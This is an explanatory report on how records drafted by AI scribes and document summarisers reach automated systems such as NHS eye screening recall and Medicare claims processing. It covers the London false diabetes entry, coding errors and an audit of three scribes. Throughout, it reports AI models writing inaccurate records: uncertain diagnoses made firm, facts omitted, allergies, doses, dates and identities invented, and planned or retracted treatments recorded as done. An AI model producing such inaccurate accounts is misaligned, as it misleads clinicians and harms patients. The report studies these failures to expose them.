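# How AI-written records shape automated decisions made downstream without human review

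## How a generated record becomes an automatic decision

Both doctors and software use medical records. A doctor opens last month's note to find out why a colleague changed a prescription. Software uses the same note, or a few codes from it, to send a letter, pay a bill or compute a score. Clinicians used to write nearly all of these records. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draft many of them, and the drafts go into the same files and reach the same software.

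A generated record is a note, summary or form that a language model drafted wholly or partly and that an organisation stores as a record of fact. A consuming system is software that acts on a record or on codes taken from it. If the record is wrong, the consuming system usually has nothing to compare it with and acts on it anyway. The result is a decision error, which is an automatic decision that differs from the one a correct record would have produced.

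AI researchers would class part of this as an alignment problem. Alignment evaluations test whether a model does what its developers and users intend, including whether it is honest about what it does not know. A model that turns a doctor's "might be" into a firm diagnosis fails on honesty, whether a person or a program reads the note.

### The tools and their spread

Three kinds of tool produce or process these records. An AI scribe listens to a consultation, or reads its transcript, and drafts the clinical note. In the usual design, speech recognition converts the audio to text and a language model converts the text to a structured note, according to PHTI's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, counted about 60 such products in use. A document summariser condenses existing paperwork, such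 as a hospital letter or a long chart, into a short entry. An automatic coding tool reads a note and proposes or assigns the standard codes that billing and other software need. PHTI also found that many scribe companies are adding coding to their products, so these categories are already starting to overlap.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, found that 28% of physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Use of AI to summarise charts rose from 12% to 28% over the same period. The survey combines coding and note-writing in one item, so it gives no figure for coding tools alone. Doximity, which runs a network for physicians, asked specifically about voice tools and found 29% using them in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025.

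Hospitals have adopted AI scribes faster than their clinicians have. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) studied the 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records, and found that by June 2025, 62.6% belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. Clinicians use the tool for a much smaller share of notes. One large academic health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and ten weeks later it was used for 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). In a network of emergency departments, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that half the clinicians had used the scribe, but that it was used for under 9% of all notes.

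Figures for the systems that receive these records are less precise. Nearly 60% of American medical health plans reported some use of AI in their workflows in 2025, according to AJMC's *Artificial Intelligence Grows Across Health Care, Led by Administrative Processes* (2026). But a receiving system doesn't need AI, and some of the most consequential ones are just a list of codes and a rule a few lines long.

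### From the consulting room to the letter

Carol Dunn, an invented patient, is 54 and lives in Leeds. She tells her GP that she is tired and always thirsty. She adds that her husband has diabetes and takes metformin. The GP says it could be diabetes or just the hot weather, and orders a blood test. On her way out, Carol mentions that she has lost some weight.

Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, which only the language model reads. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and anything the GP saw but did not mention aloud, and sometimes it also leaves out who was speaking. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis checked a sample of scribe drafts. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

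The model then compresses the transcript into a note for the GP to read, and can easily lose conditions and reasons in the process. In another Davis draft, an instruction to continue a medicine under certain conditions became "take for one month". Suppose that Carol's note lists "type 2 diabetes" as a problem and leaves out her weight loss. The diabetes is an overcall, a possible diagnosis that the model has written into the record without support from the encounter. The missing weight loss is an omission, a fact established at the encounter that the record leaves out. One Davis draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians rated both errors 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5.

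The GP is running late, skims the model's draft and approves it, a step called sign-off. The practice's record system then stores the text as the GP's own statement, and a later reader may be unable to tell which words came from the doctor and which from the model. Information about who or what wrote an entry, which source it came from and who approved it is called the entry's provenance.

A member of staff or a coding tool then adds the diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes to Carol's record. A diagnosis code is a standard identifier for a condition, in a form that software can read. English GP practices use codes from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms. The thirst, the heat and the pending blood test are recorded only in the written text.

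Each month, a national system called GP2DRS automatically collects data from GP practices for the diabetic eye screening programme, which looks for damage to the retina. NHS Digital's *GP2DRS (Diabetic eye screening programme)* explains that the system runs on business rules and maintained lists of SNOMED codes. According to the programme's page for patients, *Diabetic eye screening: use of personal information* (2024), it collects each patient's name, address, sex, date of birth, practice, NHS number, language, diagnosis of diabetes, consent status and a few other details. The list does not include the clinical note. The system also leaves out the date of diagnosis, because it isn't needed to work out whom to invite.

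NHS England's *Diabetic Retinopathy Eye Screening*, in its register of data collections, lists four conditions for selecting a patient. The patient must be currently registered with a practice, be at least 12 years old, have a current diagnosis of diabetes, and have given express or implied consent to the extraction. Carol meets all four. Her local screening service uploads the month's file to its recall system, which selects patients by their codes and invites them to screening, vaccination or review. The system sends Carol an invitation by letter. She is the first person since her GP who could notice the mistake, as was a patient in London who received a similar invitation.

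Getting off the list takes more human effort than getting on it. If the practice finds the error and deletes the code, Carol drops out of the next extract, and *Diabetic eye screening: cohort management* (2026), the guidance for local services, requires the service to ask the practice whether her absence is correct. For a newly diagnosed patient, the guidance instead sets a three-month deadline for a first screening. It also tells services to invite anyone about whom they are in doubt. This is sensible for a screening programme, because a missed case can lead to sight loss and a needless letter does much less harm, but it also makes it easier for a mistaken diagnosis to lead to an invitation.

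### The same note as a bill

If Carol had been an older woman in Ohio, her doctor's office might have sent the code to Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The office would have put it on a claim, a standard electronic form that gives the dates, the services and the reason for them in code. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how contractors process and pay these claims. The contractors handled more than 1.1 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year.

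The Medicare contractors' software first checks that the claim is complete and that the patient and provider are genuine, then looks for duplicates. It then applies over 4.5 million coding "edits", which are automatic tests for codes that do not belong together. One edit stops a doctor from billing separately for a heart rhythm strip that is already part of a full electrocardiogram. Another would catch a claim for trimming 13 toenails. Where Medicare covers a service only for certain conditions, an edit can check that the claim includes a qualifying diagnosis. People review only a small number of claims by hand, and the contractor must pay a "clean" claim, one with no visible discrepancy, within 30 days or owe interest.

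All of these edits compare a claim with other claims, reference data or policy, but not with the patient. A false diagnosis that fits the rest of the form will pass, and where coverage depends on the diagnosis, it may be why the claim is accepted.

### Why a code is harsher than prose

A sentence can express a doubt and the reason for it. "Thirst and tiredness, possibly diabetes, awaiting blood test" gives a human reader a fair picture of what the GP knew. A code picks out one concept from a fixed list, and the American list, ICD-10-CM, has no way to mark that concept as uncertain. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* counts 74,879 entries in the edition that took effect in October 2026, and many are very specific. S72.141D, for example, stands for a displaced intertrochanteric fracture of the right femur, at a follow-up visit, with the skin unbroken and the bone healing normally.

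US medical coding rules treat uncertain diagnoses differently for inpatients and outpatients. Under the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027*, if a hospital inpatient's diagnosis is still "probable", "suspected" or "possible" at discharge, the coder must "code the condition as if it existed or was established". For an outpatient, the coder must leave out the uncertain diagnosis and code the symptom or abnormal test result that prompted it. Possible diabetes is therefore coded as diabetes for an inpatient and as a symptom such as thirst for an outpatient, and neither code shows that the diagnosis was uncertain.

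The two rules expose the code to different mistakes by a language model. In a clinic, the word "possible" keeps a diagnosis off the claim, so a model that omits the word removes that protection. A model that adds a speculative "possible sepsis" to a ward patient's discharge summary, perhaps for completeness, has in effect added a sepsis diagnosis, because the word "possible" doesn't prevent coding there.

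The guidelines also include codes for a family history of a disease and for observation of a suspected condition that doctors then rule out. If Carol's father had diabetes, it can therefore be coded as family history rather than as her own diagnosis. These codes help only if the system receiving them uses them. The eye screening rule checks for a current diagnosis code, treating its presence as a yes and its absence as a no. A code can be absent because the patient is well, because nobody asked, or because a scribe left the answer out of the note, and the rule treats all three cases the same.

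### Which review is missing

Reviewing the record, the code and the decision are three separate checks. The usual reassurance about AI scribes, that "a doctor checks everything", tends to combine them into one.

Clinicians review the record when they sign it off, and this review can catch many errors. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Clinicians vary widely in how closely they check scribe drafts. In 960 notes studied by Taylor and colleagues, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. An unchanged note may be correct, so these figures cannot distinguish good drafts from inattentive reading.

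Clinicians also tend to add more to drafts than they delete. Across 248 drafts in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. The drafts may simply have been short and mostly right, but these edits are hardly evidence that clinicians were looking for diagnoses that should not be there. Omissions are difficult to catch because a note does not show what it lacks, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*. They want researchers to track errors after the note is signed, into the later notes, referrals, codes and AI summaries that reuse the text.

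Reviewers check whether the record supports the code. A professional coder may do this before billing, and an auditor may do it years later. For instance, MedPAC describes how officials estimated improper payments to Medicare's private plans by checking the plans' diagnosis codes against the medical records of 930 sampled patients. This method catches codes that the record doesn't support, but it is poor at catching false statements in the record itself, because the code and the note then agree.

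A decision is made "without human review" when nobody with the power to stop it looks at the individual patient's letter or payment before it takes effect, even if a doctor read and signed the note. People may still be involved in the process. NHS England answers "No" to the question of whether computers alone make decisions with the data, and staff at an eye screening service upload the monthly file and reconcile it with their register. Reconciling the two lists does not involve checking whether Carol has diabetes.

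### Errors that scatter and errors that tilt

The damage from the missing check depends partly on whether the errors are random or systematic, meaning that they push every decision the same way. Suppose that random mistakes misprice each of 10,000 clinic visits by about $20, as often up as down. Most of this cancels, because the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of visits. The total is typically off by about $2,000, or 20 cents a visit. If a scribe's habits instead add just $2 to every bill, none of the errors cancel and the total is off by $20,000.

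Errors that cancel out help whoever pays the total, but not the person who gets the wrong letter. Errors can also fail to cancel when the decision is a yes or no. Suppose 7,000 of 100,000 patients have diabetes, and a process gets the diabetes code wrong for a random 1% of all patients. It deletes the code from 70 patients who need it and adds it to 930 who don't. Every patient was equally likely to be miscoded, but the screening list still grows by 860 because most patients don't have diabetes.

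Payment incentives, as well as models, can tilt records. PHTI expected scribes to support higher-level coding under existing payment incentives, and warned that this could raise spending even where the codes are accurate. That would be a rise in coding intensity, which is the number and the severity or complexity of the diagnoses that providers bill for a given amount of illness or care. Market concentration can also tilt records across many hospitals. Three products account for more than 80% of the scribe installations counted in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*. If one of them regularly recorded a "possible" condition as a diagnosis, the same error could appear in hundreds of hospitals at once, and a hospital that compared its figures with its neighbours' might see nothing unusual.

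## A false diabetes entry and a screening invitation in London

The London patient who received an invitation like Carol's was a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never been diagnosed with diabetes. Nolan (2025) reported his case for Fortune that July in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The man opened the letter late one evening, worried briefly that he had a disease nobody had told him about, and then assumed it was a clerical mistake. At a routine blood test he had already booked for the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They went through his notes together and found summaries written by AI.

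The patient asked for his full record. The entry that introduced the diabetes was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a document summariser from Anima Health, a British company that sells software to GP practices. The entry appeared at about the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" and did not mention tonsillitis. It also listed type 2 diabetes, diagnosed late in 2024, and several medicines with their doses. The sender's address was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode. The patient said the details were false, and several of his other medical records, which Fortune reviewed, were consistent with his account.

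### Where the false text may have come from

When Anima released Annie, the company said the tool reads an incoming document, links it to a patient's record, writes a short summary and suggests diagnosis codes and follow-up tasks (Anima, 2024). Staff can then add the codes to the record from the same screen. A later customer story, Anima's *Boosting Patient Safety & Practice Resilience* (2025), adds that the software shows each suggested code next to a quotation from the document, so staff can see what supports it.

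"Health Hospital" in "Health City" looks like filler from a sample document, and there are at least two possible explanations. The language model may have invented the whole letter, perhaps after receiving a blank or unreadable scan, or Annie may have accurately summarised a test letter that was filed under the wrong patient. Comparing the summary with its source would expose an invention but not a misfiled test letter, because the summary of a misfiled letter would be accurate and every code would come with a genuine quotation. To catch that error, someone would have to notice that the letter was not about this patient. At Bacon Lane Surgery in Harrow, the practice in Anima's customer story, the software matched 89% of documents to patients automatically and staff matched the rest.

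Anima did not answer Fortune's questions, and nobody appears to have published a technical explanation.

### Human error or a bad draft

Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke to Fortune for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, a member of staff who condenses incoming letters for the record, noticed the mistake and corrected it, but was then distracted and saved the original version instead. He also said that AI never processes documents at the practice, that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person reviews each document before filing it.

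Another NHS employee told Fortune that such slips are "fairly inevitable if you have an AI system producing completely inaccurate summaries". The employee added that many elderly or less literate patients might never know there was a problem.

Both can be right, since the error required both a false draft and the slip that let it into the record. But if Noble's account is accurate, someone read the draft and saw that it was wrong, which is what people usually hope a review will achieve. The false version could still go into the record afterwards, so more careful reading would not have prevented this error.

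How often this happens depends on the number of documents as well as on the staff. Bacon Lane's single full-time administrator handles more than 2,000 documents a month, and the median document takes about a minute from arrival to filing. Over one week, staff removed an average of 0.6 suggested codes per document and added 1.2. Many of the removed codes were probably redundant rather than false, but at that rate the practice depends on someone making about 1,200 deletions a month.

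Suppose that one draft in 500 contains a serious false diagnosis and that staff miss one in 20 of those. Both rates are invented for illustration. A practice as busy as Bacon Lane would then file a false diagnosis about once every five months, and each would look like an isolated error. Anima served more than 200 clinics in January 2024. If all of them were that busy, they would file about 40 a month in total.

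No later findings on the London case seem to be public, but there is more evidence about the wider problem. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found such errors. The British medicines regulator has asked GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. These reports make it harder to treat the London entry as a one-off, though neither shows that Annie repeated the mistake.

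### Did the entry cause the invitation?

Fortune saw the false entry, and the NHS's spokesman admitted that a member of staff had saved the wrong version. The link between the entry and the screening letter is an inference, since Nolan writes that the invitation was "presumedly" based on the summary.

The wrong summary alone does not explain the invitation, because GP2DRS, the monthly extract, uses diagnosis codes rather than written summaries. Nolan's article does not mention a diabetes code in the man's record. But Annie suggests codes along with its summaries, so the person who saved the wrong summary may well have saved a wrong code too.

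Patients can also get onto the list because some practices refer them by hand, or because a laboratory error leads to a false diagnosis. NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) HbA1c analyser issue detailed analysis file* concerns a model of blood analyser that gave results that were too high at some laboratories in 2024/25. The analyser measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, and the high results led to reports of people wrongly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Neither explanation fits the London case as well as the Annie entry does, since nobody had told the man he was diabetic and his other records contradicted it. The date and author of any diabetes code in his record would probably show how he got onto the list.

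### Which steps a person checks

GP2DRS uses the date of the latest change in a patient's diabetes status to work out whether the diagnosis is current. It then compares each month's patients with the previous month's and flags those who are new, those whose details have changed and those who have dropped out. Each local screening service uses the results to update its register, which the NHS calls the single collated list.

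| Step | Who or what does it | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise and code a hospital letter | Document tool and practice staff | Whether the summary and codes are right |
| Extract patients with a current diabetes code | GP2DRS | Nothing about the individual patient |
| Upload the monthly file | Screening staff | Whether the upload is complete and accurate |
| Reconcile the file with the register | Screening staff, with software | Whether the two lists agree, and why anyone has dropped out |
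| Send the invitation | Recall system | No routine check of the diagnosis |
| Open the letter | Patient | Whether the diagnosis makes sense |

When someone on the register no longer appears in the extract, the 2024 register guidance in *Diabetic eye screening* requires at least two attempts to find out whether that person has diabetes. The service must also get evidence that the practice has read its query. It sends no such query about a single new name with a diabetes code, although a large batch of unknown names can trigger an investigation. NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* describes the extract as "entirely reliant on correct information being recorded in GP systems".

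A patient's surprise at being invited doesn't necessarily alert the screening service to an error. Because the extract is automatic, some people with real diabetes are invited before their GP has told them the diagnosis. Under the 2026 cohort guidance in *Diabetic eye screening*, staff should send these people back to their GP, and the patients can postpone the appointment. This reasonable advice would have sent the London man to the right place, but he would have sounded just like a newly diagnosed patient to the person answering the phone.

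### Errors that produce no letter

The London man could question the diagnosis because he received a letter. When a wrong code removes someone from a list, the patient receives no letter and has little reason to suspect a mistake.

Before 2014, many GPs used the code "Diabetes resolved" for patients whose blood sugar had returned to normal after treatment such as a pancreas transplant or intensive weight loss. The code took these patients off the eye screening list, even though a rapid improvement in blood sugar may increase the risk of retinal damage. PHE Screening's *Audits can ensure patients don't slip through diabetic eye screening net* (2016) describes a local audit of people whose screening had stopped because the service had recorded them as "never had diabetes" or "no longer diabetic". Between 4% and 5% of them did have diabetes and should have been receiving invitations.

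Many of the GPs who chose "resolved" presumably meant that the patient's blood sugar was now normal, but the code caused the recall system to stop sending invitations. The right code was "Diabetes in remission", which keeps the patient on the list for life. A language model could easily treat "resolved" and "in remission" as synonyms when it summarises a letter, and most human readers would not object.

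Manual referral also left people out without anyone noticing. *National guidance helps manage and prevent incidents in diabetic eye screening services* (Rodriguez, 2016) describes serious incidents across England in which people with diabetes were missing from local registers. A comment below the article reports a Gloucestershire study that compared the screening service's manual list for 54 practices with an automatic extract of patients coded as diabetic. The manual list had 14,771 people, and the extract found another 709, including 23 diagnosed more than five years earlier. So the kind of automatic extract that probably led to the London letter also finds people whom manual referral misses. The Yorkshire and Humber Public Health Network describes an audit of late referrals to eye screening that identified one patient whose sight had worsened because of the delay.

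Such errors can last for years. Incomplete GP registrations kept 5,261 people from being invited to screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm and for bowel, breast and cervical cancer, according to Digital Health News' *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025). The problem dated back to 2008, and the NHS identified it in 2024 after a few patients told their GPs they had not been invited. About ten of the people affected may have died since, though it is unclear whether screening could have saved any of them.

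### The wrong vaccination code

A larger coding error came to light in 2025. Most GP practices in England use Accurx, a service that can message a group of patients at once and save a SNOMED code to each patient's record. When sending vaccination invitations, staff at some practices selected the wrong code from a menu. They chose the code for giving the vaccine instead of the code for inviting someone to have it, so patients who had only been invited were recorded as vaccinated.

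As health secretary, Streeting (2025) told Parliament that the total was around 57,000 records in 337 practices. Most concerned the vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections. North East London ICB, the local NHS body, warned in *SNOMED Code in Vaccine Invitations* that unvaccinated people with the wrong code might not receive further invitations.

According to Accurx's *INC-1390 FAQs*, the first sign of a problem came in February 2025, when the company learned from the data that users were adding the RSV code to records and then quickly deleting it. Accurx reworded the code's description to distinguish it more clearly from the invitation code. Practices then used the RSV code less in group messages and the invitation code more. In June the company removed all 15 of its codes for recording that a vaccine had been given.

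Digital Health News' *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* (2025) reported that Accurx's chief executive said there had been no technical fault, while NHS England called the problem "an IT issue". Staff chose the wrong code, but they apparently did so less often once the menu was clearer. Similarly, if a person in London saved the wrong summary, a different design might have made that mistake less likely.

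The figure of 57,000 probably overstates the harm. Some of the codes may have recorded real vaccinations, and staff had already deleted others. Some patients received several of the messages, so a false code did not always stop further invitations. Streeting said in July 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had been harmed.

### When a letter does not reveal the error

In 2004 a clinician recorded 11-year-old Alexander Reid's height as 145 cm and his weight as 145 kg. This gave him a body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, of 68.97. At age nine, his BMI had been 14.88. In 2021 he received an invitation to a Covid vaccination earlier than his age alone would have allowed. He didn't understand why, and nobody could tell him, according to the coroner's report *Alexander Reid* (Longstaff, 2024).

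Reid had a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine on March 21. New official advice on April 7 was that people under 30 should not start with that vaccine, but those who had already had one dose should have the second. He had his second dose in May and died in June, aged 28, of a blood clot in the brain linked to the vaccine.

Relying on expert evidence, the coroner found that the false BMI had caused the early invitation. The doctors' union, the BMA (2024), accepted this and wrote that the weight error "informed the decision by NHS England". In its reply to the coroner, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2024), NHS England said the BMI was unlikely to have caused the national system to select him. That system replaced BMI readings more than five years old with a default of 31 and capped recent readings at 47. However, local areas could draw up their own lists, and NHS England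 said it could not comment on how those worked. The cause of his invitation therefore remained in dispute even after an inquest. The London case has had no public inquiry, so Nolan's "presumedly" is the right word for it.

Reid's invitation didn't lead anyone to the error, although there were several chances to find it. TPP, which supplied his practice's software, said in its reply, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2024), that GPs had instructions to check every patient the system flagged as high risk. TPP also thought the vaccinator probably had no access to Reid's GP record. To a patient, an early vaccine in a pandemic looks like good luck rather than a mistake. An invitation to diabetic eye screening names a disease, so a healthy person can say they don't have it. But a patient who already believes the diagnosis, for example because a GP based it on a faulty analyser's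 result, would find the letter normal.

NHS England told the coroner that it would work towards showing patients in the NHS App the data that put them on such lists. If the app had already shown this data, Reid would have had a number to dispute.

### What a correction reaches

An English GP practice can correct a false diabetes code by marking it as "in error" or by adding "Diabetes resolved", which is acceptable even when the original diagnosis was wrong. Either way, once the practice confirms that it meant to remove the patient, the screening service moves the patient "off register". This stops the invitations but leaves the patient's entry in the service's database.

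Adding a "diabetes resolved" code overrides the old diabetes code but leaves it in the record. This works for GP2DRS, which uses the latest status. Software that searched for any diabetes code, whatever its date, would still count the patient as diabetic. The patient could also return to the screening list if someone coded the false diagnosis again from an old letter or summary.

In the London case, removing a diabetes code would not have corrected the summary, which would still have described diabetes, angina and a list of medicines. A doctor in a hurry could believe it, and another AI tool asked to summarise the man's history could repeat it.

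Eye screening is a favourable case because practices send the register fresh data every month. Someone has to track down other copies. In *Potential incorrect SNOMED code selected in vaccine invitations* (2025), a letter to practices, Accurx told staff to open each old group message, download its list of patients and identify those whose records had received the code. Staff then had to check whether each patient had received or declined the vaccine before correcting the record. The average practice had fewer than 200 cases to review. If a patient had since changed practices, the old practice had to send a separate correction form. The NHS also had to consider whether to adjust payments to practices.

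Old errors can also move with the record. When Reid's practice changed software in April 2019, the false BMI, by then 15 years old, went into the new system. Nearly two years later he was in the queue for a vaccine.

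## An audit of three commercial AI scribes

The London patient found his false diabetes entry by luck, and such cases are a poor guide to how often AI tools make mistakes. Measuring that requires comparing many notes with the conversations behind them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for three commercial AI scribes, which they call Scribes A, B and C. They found at least one verified error in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%).

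The authors work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They published their prompts, code and findings, but not the notes, because the products' terms restrict republication. Outsiders can therefore rerun the method but can't recheck the three products' scores.

### How the audit worked

The scribes wrote up the same 142 consultations, except for one that only Scribe C covered. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated visits to American clinics, and 40 were scenarios the team wrote. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats.

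Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, then searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to check.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each candidate. Both had the full note and transcript, and were instructed to reject the candidate if they could justify doing so. They agreed to keep 423 candidates and disagreed on 812. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the disagreements and kept another 195, for a total of 618 verified findings, about one in ten of the candidates checked.

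Several searches could find the same mistake, so 618 overstates the number of separate errors, which Fox and colleagues estimate at about 265. Repeats don't affect the share of notes with at least one error, which makes it the safer figure.

The team set deliberate traps for a scribe in thirty of its own scenarios, but these did not inflate the overall error rate. The models verified an error in 18.3% of notes from the trapped scenarios and in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings. The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but these do not rank the products fairly because Scribe A did not have to recognize speech from audio.

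In checks on samples of the findings, a physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12. The team had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated as important but rejected, without telling the clinicians which were which. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors, so in total they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. These checks can't show whether nearly everything the models flagged was a real error or whether clinicians tend to agree when someone points to a possible mistake.

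### Actors instead of patients, and no patient record

The audit involved no live patients, and real consultations are longer and messier than those in the audit. The scribes also received no patient records. In a real clinic, the record system often supplies the patient's name, sex and date of visit, so a scribe may be less likely to make them up.

To see how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues recalculated the rate without two kinds of error. Excluding invented names and sexes lowers it from 31.3% to 27.3%, and also excluding invented dates lowers it to 24.8%. Most of the flagged notes therefore contained other kinds of error. The 24.8% is still not an estimate for a scribe connected to a patient record, because such a scribe might also avoid other errors or might make new ones, for example by copying an old diagnosis into today's note.

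The audit also had no notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether scribes make records better or worse. Other evidence is mixed. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a 2026 comparison of 11 scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, in which blinded raters scored the human notes higher. But in *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British GPs, 55% of those who used a scribe rated its notes better than their standard ones. These results may be compatible, since a person writing a note for a test probably takes more care than a GP with a full waiting room.

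### Which errors could reach a consuming system

An error in a note affects an automatic decision only if it reaches a field that software reads, such as a list of allergies or medicines, a test value, a date or a code. The audit included no such software, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the kind of information affected.

| Failure in the note | Verified findings (estimated separate errors) | Software that could act on it |
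|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 (47) | Prescribing software |
| Invented name or sex | 93 (49) | Software that matches documents to patients |
| Stated diagnosis missing | 53 (32) | Recall, billing and risk-scoring systems |
| Vague timing turned into an exact date | 44 (20) | Any rule with a time limit |
| Examination recorded after a remote consultation | 42 (13) | Little, unless it includes a measurement |
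| Planned test recorded as done | 32 (no estimate) | Billing and reminder systems |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 (2) | Billing systems |

Errors about allergies and medicines are the largest group. They are also among the most likely to affect automated decisions, because prescribing software commonly checks new drugs against a patient's recorded allergies and current medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. If staff copied the false allergy into the patient's list, the software would warn against aspirin, which doctors give early when they suspect a heart attack. Other notes left out an allergy answer that the patient had given, which is harder to notice because the software gives no warning.

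The scribes also confused medicines. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. It also replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. A program that infers illnesses from medicines could then count the patient as having high blood pressure.

Invented identities may do less damage than they appear to. When a patient gave his name as John Smith, Scribe C described him as "a 32-year-old woman". It named another patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. Screening programmes normally take a patient's name and sex from registration data, so neither mistake would reach them. The larger risk is in filing. Tools such as Anima's match most documents to patients automatically, so a wrong name could send a letter to the wrong record.

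The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A, which omitted them in 22 of the 141 consultations it wrote up, across both of its note formats. In one case the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but no diagnosis. A coder might then record only the symptoms, and a system using the record would treat the patient as not having the condition. A clinic that used Scribe A could therefore lose diagnoses steadily rather than at random. Changing products would not remove the wider problem, because every broad type of failure in the audit occurred in more than one product.

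Exact dates can matter more to software than to a doctor. One patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C wrote that it began on August 9, 2026, based on the day the team ran the test. The models rated only two of the 44 findings in this group as highly important. That seems right for a doctor, who rarely needs the exact day. But an automated rule with a time limit will use the date in the record, whether it was reported or guessed. In a separate group of errors, "last December" became December 2025, although the patient's stated age contradicted it.

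Some notes of remote consultations recorded physical examinations that hadn't happened. In one telephone call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section that described the rash. A doctor who read the note later would trust that description more than the patient's own account, while most software would ignore it.

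Numbers are different because software reads them easily. Scribe C recorded a patient's home temperature reading as an observed measurement and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C. A simple plausibility check would catch this error, as it would Alexander Reid's weight of 145 kg. Other false numbers look normal. A patient recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%, and Scribe B wrote 7.0%. A rule with a threshold of 7.5% would treat those two values differently.

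Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. One note listed an electrocardiogram as done when the clinician had only proposed booking one. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. Staff made a similar mistake with the Accurx codes when they recorded vaccine invitations as vaccinations. Wrongly recording a test as done can stop a reminder for it when the patient still needs it. In the United States, it could also lead to a bill, which Medicare's automatic edits would probably pass if the codes were compatible.

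The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still. The clinician suggested one and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar error. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into any existing category, because the scribe neither invented the splint nor misheard it. All 11 findings came from that one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often it does.

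### Why the rate depends on the counting method

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again under a different instruction. The original instruction included "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain". Under the new one, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note went into the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

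| Who checked the candidates | Share of candidates verified | Share of notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The top and bottom rows used the same notes, evidence and model. Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidates verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The headline figure of one note in three is therefore close to what one particularly strict model would have produced alone.

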